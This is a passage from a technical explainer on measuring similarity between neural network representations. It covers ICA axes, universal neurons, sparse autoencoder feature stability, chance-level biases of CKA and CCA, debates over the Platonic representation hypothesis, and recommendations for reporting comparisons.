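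2. Rotate each whitened space until its coordinates look as far from Gaussian as possible, by some chosen measure. If there is one best set of axes, both networks get the same axes up to order and sign.

If the original spaces match only to within an error ε after the best linear map, the ICA coordinates match to within Kε + K′ε². K and K′ depend on the variances of the representation and on the measure of non-Gaussianity. Whitening magnifies errors in directions with little variance. ICA also fails if the representation is Gaussian, because rotating whitened Gaussian data doesn't change its distribution.

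In the paired training runs described earlier, the best rigid map reduced the error compared with a permutation, and ICA achieved between 25% and 59% of that reduction. This is evidence that the runs share some axes. The 25% figure was for Pythia-160M, where the error fell only from 0.219 to 0.202 of the space's diameter.

The axes can be useful even if other runs don't share them. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells, then trained collections of decision trees to detect whether a particular gene had been altered. Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so their results depend on the choice of axes. On images from new experimental plates, ICA gave the best results for all six genes. For MTOR, the AUROC was 0.705 with ICA, 0.690 with whitening alone, and 0.679 with whitening and a random rotation.

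*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) found that the ICA axes of text embeddings are sparse and interpretable. The cosine between two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their coordinates. When the coordinates are sparse, most of these products are small, and the few large ones show which meanings the two texts share. The axes explain why two texts have a particular cosine in one network, but they don't establish that another network would give the same cosine.

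### Do individual neurons match?

A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately gives a hidden layer natural axes, as Godfrey and colleagues showed for ReLU. The units could still represent different features in different training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They classed a neuron as universal if each other model had a neuron whose responses to the same inputs matched its responses much more closely than random mixtures of neurons did. Only 1% to 5% of neurons met this standard, and most of those had a clear interpretation.

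Despite the low share, the other models may still contain the remaining neurons' information, carried jointly by several neurons along different axes, as Li and colleagues suggested for their image classifiers. One-to-one matching is also awkward when layers differ in width. In 2023, Khosla and Williams introduced soft matching, which can divide one neuron's weight among several partners. If one layer has three neurons and the other has two, each of the three has a weight of 1/3, and each of the two must receive a total of 1/2. Unlike CKA or the Procrustes distance, soft matching is sensitive to rotation. If randomly rotating one network's representation makes the match worse, the two networks have similarities in their axes as well as in their overall geometry.

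### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, which needn't align with neurons and often far outnumber the dimensions of the space. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features depend on the autoencoder's random seed. They kept the language model and the data fixed, so autoencoders with different seeds received identical activations and no unknown matrix A was involved.

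Each feature of an autoencoder has an encoder vector, which detects it in the activations, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, maximising the average cosine similarity, once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

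Some features that only one of the two autoencoders found were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its best match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Interpretability therefore does not guarantee that a second autoencoder would find the same feature.

Earlier studies found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute much of the difference from their own results to the earlier studies' smaller dictionaries and type of autoencoder. Their own ReLU autoencoders, trained with a penalty on total feature activity, agreed more than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active features for each input.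 Agreement also fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart in 75% of the other autoencoders, but many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary on a different model and compared only decoder vectors.

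Removing unstable features changed the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatically written explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

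Although the unstable features didn't recur individually, they occupied a similar subspace in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often learn different axes for the same subspace, a difference that an unknown linear map would also produce. However, the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, so even two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably.

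Differences between networks are another reason their autoencoders can disagree. Yao and colleagues show that multiplying every decoder vector by A gives a dictionary for the second network with exactly the same feature activations. But the reconstruction error h − ĥ becomes A(h − ĥ), and training minimises its squared length. If A stretches some directions, a new autoencoder trained on the second network will give errors in those directions more weight and may learn different features, even though the two networks compute the same function.

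McCann avoided these complications by applying a single autoencoder to all the Pythia runs after rotating their activations. A researcher who trains a separate autoencoder on each network needs to know, as a baseline, how many features two autoencoders trained on the same network share. If they share only 42%, a similar figure across two networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

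## When do similarity scores mislead?

A similarity score, like a count of shared features, has to be compared with a baseline. The score can be close to 1 for two unrelated representations and close to 0 for two networks that perform the same computation.

### Chance can produce a high score

Let X and Y each hold n inputs and d units, and fill both with independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Nothing connects the two, but the common measures don't return 0:

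| d/n | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The CKA column is d/(n + d), which follows from an approximation quoted in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024). In the tables of inner products that CKA compares, each diagonal entry (an input's inner product with itself) is about d, while the other entries are about √d in size. As d grows, both tables approach a multiple of the identity matrix, so the cosine between them approaches 1 even though their off-diagonal entries are unrelated.

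CCA gives unrelated networks higher scores as their number of units, d, approaches the number of inputs, n. After centring, each unit's activations form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and X's d units span a d-dimensional subspace. On average, a fraction d/(n − 1) of a random vector's squared length lies in that subspace, so mean squared CCA is about d/n. Once d reaches n − 1, both networks span the whole space and every correlation equals 1. The scores in the last row are low only because the formula adds up n − 1 correlations but divides by d, which is larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports the same rise and fall of mean CCA in simulations.

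To find the chance level for real activations, one can shuffle one network's inputs so that each row of X is paired with a random row of Y. The mean squared CCA, averaged over all shuffles, is d/(n − 1) for any data of full rank. Roeder and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison used 768 components and about 2,000 sentences, so its chance level would be 0.38 if each sentence supplied one vector. That level would be the same for every layer, so chance can't explain why the last layers scored highest.

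For linear CKA, *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average over shuffles as

√(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1)

where P_X and P_Y are the participation ratios defined earlier, which measure the effective number of dimensions. This can be far below the Gaussian figure. With 4,096 units, 1,024 inputs and a participation ratio of 20 in both networks, the baseline is 0.02, whereas d/(n + d) would give 0.80. It is therefore better to compute the baseline from the activations than to infer it from the width.

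Debiased CKA removes the diagonal entries that cause the problem. Let K and L be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to 0, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be their row sums. Then compute

H(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L))

The last two terms of H do the centring. The score averages exactly 0 over shuffles, with a typical deviation of √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so it can be slightly negative.

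Murphy and colleagues applied this correction when comparing two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high, but it hardly fell when they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture. Debiased CKA was 0 for the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and still about 0 for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head.

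The bias also affects networks that are related. Suppose each unit of X has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in Y and is uncorrelated with every other unit. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be 0.25. With n inputs and d units per network, it is about (0.25n + d)/(n + d), which is 0.63 for d = n and 0.92 for d = 8n. For a fixed number of inputs, wider networks therefore appear more alike even if their true similarity is constant.

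### An untrained network is a different baseline

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the bias in model fingerprinting, which tries to determine whether one language model was derived from another. One published method, REEF, computes CKA on 200 texts and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. For independent Gaussian data with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, Tang and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.976, which debiasing reduced to 0.001.

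The correction had a much smaller effect on real models. Pairs drawn from seven language models, none derived from another, had debiased scores between 0.61 and 0.80. After Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46. Shuffling destroys any relationship between the inputs, but two untrained networks still receive the same texts and probably preserve some of the similarities between those texts. The increase from 0.46 to the trained average of 0.69 is therefore a better measure of what training adds than the full 0.69.

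Even an unbiased score of 0.7 is poor evidence that two models came from the same base model. In REEF's setting, a small Qwen3 model had an unbiased score of 0.685 with an unrelated Qwen2.5 model and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Reporting only the highest similarity score between two models' layers can make deeper models look more alike, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers often do this because they don't know in advance which layers correspond. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs, while two 12-layer models have 144. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3.0 standard deviations above the average for 768 pairs and about 2.5 for 144. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

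Gröger and colleagues correct for this by putting the search inside the shuffling test:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, using the same order in all its layers. Score every pair again and keep the maximum. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Pool these maxima with s and find the value τ that only about 5% of them exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

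For example, if s = 0.60 and τ = 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. Identical representations still score 1. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the raw maximum rose as the models grew from 2 to 128 layers, while the calibrated maximum stayed level. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

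The best-known claim that depends on such scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. As evidence, they fed pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They found that the better the language model, the more closely its organisation of the captions matched the vision models' organisation of the pictures.

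Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs, on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The ratio d/n went as high as 8. They then computed how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
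| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The neighbour score was almost unaffected because its chance level is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, whatever the width. Distances between neighbours didn't converge after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since spaces with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse.

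All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance, both by CKA and by neighbours. The increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Gröger and colleagues describe their result as a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence, which leaves open whether convergence happens.

### Are the shared neighbourhoods really local?

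Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%. In a collection this small, a picture of a car may have no other car nearby, so its neighbours are the least dissimilar pictures available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same queries and increased the number of candidate neighbours to 15 million. The overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the study instead kept k at 1% of the candidates, the overlap was stable as the collection grew.

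Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every scale, whereas the overlap between pictures and text fell by a factor of 17 over the same range. Chance agreement fell by a factor of almost 15,000, so the overlap grew relative to chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the large collections, so the fall is mostly specific to comparisons between pictures and text. Stronger language models also lost their advantage at k = 10 with a million candidates, but regained it when k was 1% of the candidates. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

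*From Plato to Aristotle* agrees that the number of inputs sets the scale of a neighbour score, and found that scores for k = 10 and k = 100 are comparable when k/n is the same. It also disputes the evidence against global convergence. Its argument is that the calibration threshold comes from whichever layers have the highest chance level, which needn't be the layers with the highest score. Suppose a small and a large model each have two layers to compare with a vision model:

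| | Score of layer 1 (chance) | Score of layer 2 (chance) | Calibrated maximum | Layer 1 calibrated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Large model | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.45) | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The calibrated maximum falls with size, even though the best layer becomes more similar to the vision model by both of the other measures. It falls because layer 2, whose effective dimension grows, has a higher chance level.

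Something similar may happen in real models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum CKA score changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold, the correlation only changed from 0.93 to 0.89. When CKA was measured at a layer fixed in advance, either halfway through or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families tested. But the explanation is incomplete. The researchers predicted that calibrating each pair of LLaMA-1 layers before taking the maximum would preserve the positive trend, but the correlation was −0.88. The LLaMA-1 trend is also based on only three model sizes.

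The two papers' results also conflict for debiased CKA. Its chance level is 0 for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 in *From Plato to Aristotle*, but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' table. One paper measured trends within each model family and the other across families, which may or may not explain the difference. It is therefore still an open question whether global similarity increases with capability.

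*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference between neighbour scores and CKA is whether they use the size of distances, not whether they are local or global. Neighbour scores record only which inputs are related, whereas CKA depends on numerical similarities. To test the two differences separately, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores the size of distances. It connects all the inputs in each space by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input, and counts the links that appear in both trees. This overlap increased with capability even after calibration.

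They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two spaces, and the trends flattened as τ became smaller. Lengths that differ by 10% get a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1 but 0.00007 at τ = 0.01, so the flattening at small τ shows only that distances don't match closely.

The spanning tree also captures less global structure than it appears to. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The overlap score from You et al. is therefore mostly a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1.

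None of these four papers settles whether a linear map connects vision and language models, because none of the disputed scores tests for one. Stretching, which is linear, can lower both CKA and neighbour overlap, as in the three-label example, while a nonlinear distortion may leave every neighbour in place. Merullo and colleagues, whose 2023 work Koepke and colleagues cite, provided more direct evidence by training a linear map that carried the output of a frozen vision model into a frozen language model.

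### One outlier can decide the score

CKA squares variances, so a single extreme input can outweigh all the others. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues copied a representation and moved one input in the copy. This brought the CKA between the original and the copy almost to 0, although a classifier could separate the classes as well as before. They could also edit several layers of a network to obtain CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the network did.

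To show the size of the effect, the table gives linear CKA after moving one input at a right angle to its original position, either in one of two identical copies of a representation or in both of two unrelated representations. Each representation has 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in each dimension, so a typical input is 10 units from the centre.

| Distance moved, relative to a typical input's distance from the centre | Identical spaces, moved in one | Unrelated spaces, moved in both |
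|---|---|---|
| Not moved | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 times | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 30 times | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 100 times | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The problem in the right-hand column is more worrying because comparing the score with a shuffled baseline doesn't reveal it. After shuffling, the two extreme inputs almost never coincide, so the baseline stays low and the observed score looks highly significant. Debiased CKA helps with a single shared outlier, whose largest contribution is on the diagonal, but not with several inputs that are extreme in the same direction.

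Mean CCA in the left-hand column never falls below 0.99, because 99 of the 100 dimensions still match exactly. Regression is less robust. When the outlier lies at 100 times the typical distance, it accounts for most of the variance in the altered copy, and the best linear map from the original explains only 18% of the copy's variance.

A researcher can check for outliers by recomputing the score without the few inputs that have the longest vectors. Another option is to limit extreme values before comparing. Huh and colleagues' protocol cuts activations off at the 95th percentile and rescales each vector to length 1. Such choices can reverse the result. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, CKA measured halfway through the BLOOMZ language models had a correlation with model size of 0.70 under this protocol and −1.00 with rescaling alone. For neighbour overlap, the correlation changed from 0.84 to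 −0.92.

### Changes in behaviour that a score misses

A score can also stay high when a representation has lost something important. If a layer has 768 principal components and the variance of the i-th is proportional to 1/i, deleting all but the first ten removes 59% of the variance, and any probe that relied on the other 758 components will fail. Linear CKA between the original and the reduced representation is still 0.97. The rescaled Procrustes similarity is 0.64, because it depends on the variances rather than their squares, as CKA does. Mean CCA is 0.01, which is too low if the deleted components were mostly noise.

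In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore those that don't. To test this, they made changes such as varying the random seed and deleting principal components, then checked whether the measured dissimilarity increased with the difference in behaviour, such as probe accuracy. In the language model BERT and in ResNet image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA tracked behaviour better than the CCA measures did, but in some settings all the measures failed.

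Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended the idea to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. In two of their six tests, they checked whether a measure follows differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. In three others, they trained groups of networks in different ways, for instance with different shares of random labels, and checked whether networks from the same group score higher than networks from different groups. In the last, they checked whether neighbouring layers score higher than distant ones.

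No measure performed best throughout. Linear CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on image models and eleventh on networks that process graphs. The next table gives some of the results for BERT and ResNet-18. The prediction columns give each measure's correlation with the similarity of the networks' predicted probabilities. The shortcut columns show how well each measure separated networks that had learned to rely to different degrees on a planted clue, where 1 is perfect.

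| Measure | Predictions, BERT | Predictions, ResNet-18 | Shortcut, BERT | Shortcut, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

In the benchmark, nearly every measure that compares inputs or aligns spaces distinguished the ResNets that used the shortcut from those that didn't, but none did so reliably for BERT models. So a measure that works on one kind of network may fail on another.

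PWCCA and regression, the two measures most closely tied to linear maps, did worst at tracking differences in BERT's predictions, so a difference in PWCCA is a poor guide to a difference in behaviour. Both measures may still be right about linear agreement. The networks in this test differed only in their seeds, and the researchers acknowledge that a small change in predictions may come from the classifier on top of the representation.

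### Simple features dominate the variance

Ding and colleagues deleted components deliberately, but training itself can leave important features with little variance. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks represent some features much more strongly and consistently than others. A simple feature, meaning one close to a linear function of the input, tends to account for more of the variance than a complex one, even if the network computes both. They show that this imbalance can bias conclusions from PCA, regression and comparisons of pairwise distances.

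CKA exaggerates the imbalance in variance, as it did for the two networks that each had 1,000 low-variance directions the other lacked. If two networks share a simple feature with variance 10 and each also has its own unrelated complex feature with variance 1, their linear CKA is 0.99. CKA will also rate a network that computes both features as almost identical to a network that computes only the simple feature.

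Koepke and colleagues found a similar concentration in real models. They compared a vision model's representations of ImageNet pictures with language models' representations of long captions. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. When they kept only these three, the rank correlation between the two models' pairwise distances was 0.75, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each model's agreement with its own full representation kept improving as they added the remaining directions, so those directions weren't noise. CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of its level between two vision models, while the rank correlation was only 51% to 58% of its level.

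I am less sure of Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the disagreement is about fine detail. When they compared distances only between pictures of the same class, the correlation between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of that between vision models. For distances between class averages, the correlation was 0.79, or 84% of the lowest score for two vision models. By this comparison, vision and language models agree about equally well within classes and between them.

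One remedy is to remove what the simple features explain before comparing the networks. If the class label is such a feature, one can subtract each class's average from the activations and compute the score on the remainder. For a particular complex feature, training a probe for it on both networks is more informative than any overall score.

### The same computation with a different geometry

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how different the representations of the same computation can be. This technique performs arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the correct answer. The intermediate values look random to anyone without the key, so comparing them with those of an ordinary calculation would suggest that the two calculations have nothing in common.

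Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a milder version in trained networks in 2019. They studied thousands of recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step, on tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives occasional pulses on three channels and must store the sign of the latest pulse on each. It can store the eight possible combinations as eight fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. A fixed point is a state that the network stays in until a new pulse arrives. A pulse that changes the sign on one channel moves the state along an edge to a neighbouring corner.

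Networks with different architectures often had the same pattern of fixed points and transitions, but the geometry of their states differed considerably, which lowered their CCA scores. Stretching or shearing the cube doesn't change CCA, so the states must have differed by more than a linear map. For instance, one network's cube might have curved edges where another's are straight, though both networks would remember the three signs equally well.

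CCA still worked as a test for linear maps, since there was no exact linear map to find. But a low score does not imply that the networks solve the task differently. To compare the solutions, Maheswaranathan and colleagues located the networks' fixed points, recorded which inputs move the state between them, and approximated the dynamics around each fixed point with a linear system.

### What to report

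A sound comparison of two networks reports enough for a reader to tell these cases apart:

- The exact measure and implementation, including whether CKA is debiased, together with the number of inputs, the widths and the participation ratios. The preprocessing belongs here too, since it reversed the BLOOMZ trends.
- How the researchers chose the layers. If they searched for the best pair, they should include the search in the shuffling test and also give scores at depths fixed in advance. Choosing the layers on one set of inputs and scoring them on another avoids the problem altogether.
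- Scores for shuffled inputs, for untrained copies of the same networks, and for a pair that ought to agree, such as two seeds of one model.
- For neighbour scores, both k and n, with results for several values of k/n.
- The score without the most extreme inputs, and without the leading principal components.
- The held-out error of a fitted linear map in each direction, if the claim is that the spaces are linearly related. CKA can't replace this, since two models with identical outputs can have a CKA as low as 1/√m.
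- A test of whatever the comparison is for, such as the accuracy of a transferred probe. Stitching accuracy alone is not enough, because a stitching layer can succeed by matching clusters.

For example, a debiased CKA of 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose shuffled inputs score 0.00, untrained copies of the networks score 0.46, and two seeds of the same model score 0.95. The networks clearly have something in common, but the untrained copies already reach about two thirds of their score, and 0.70 is only about halfway from 0.46 to 0.95. If the best linear map from each network to the other explains 90% of the variance on new inputs, much of the shortfall is probably because the networks stretch some directions by different amounts. If it explains only 40%, the networks differ in ways that no linear map can account for.
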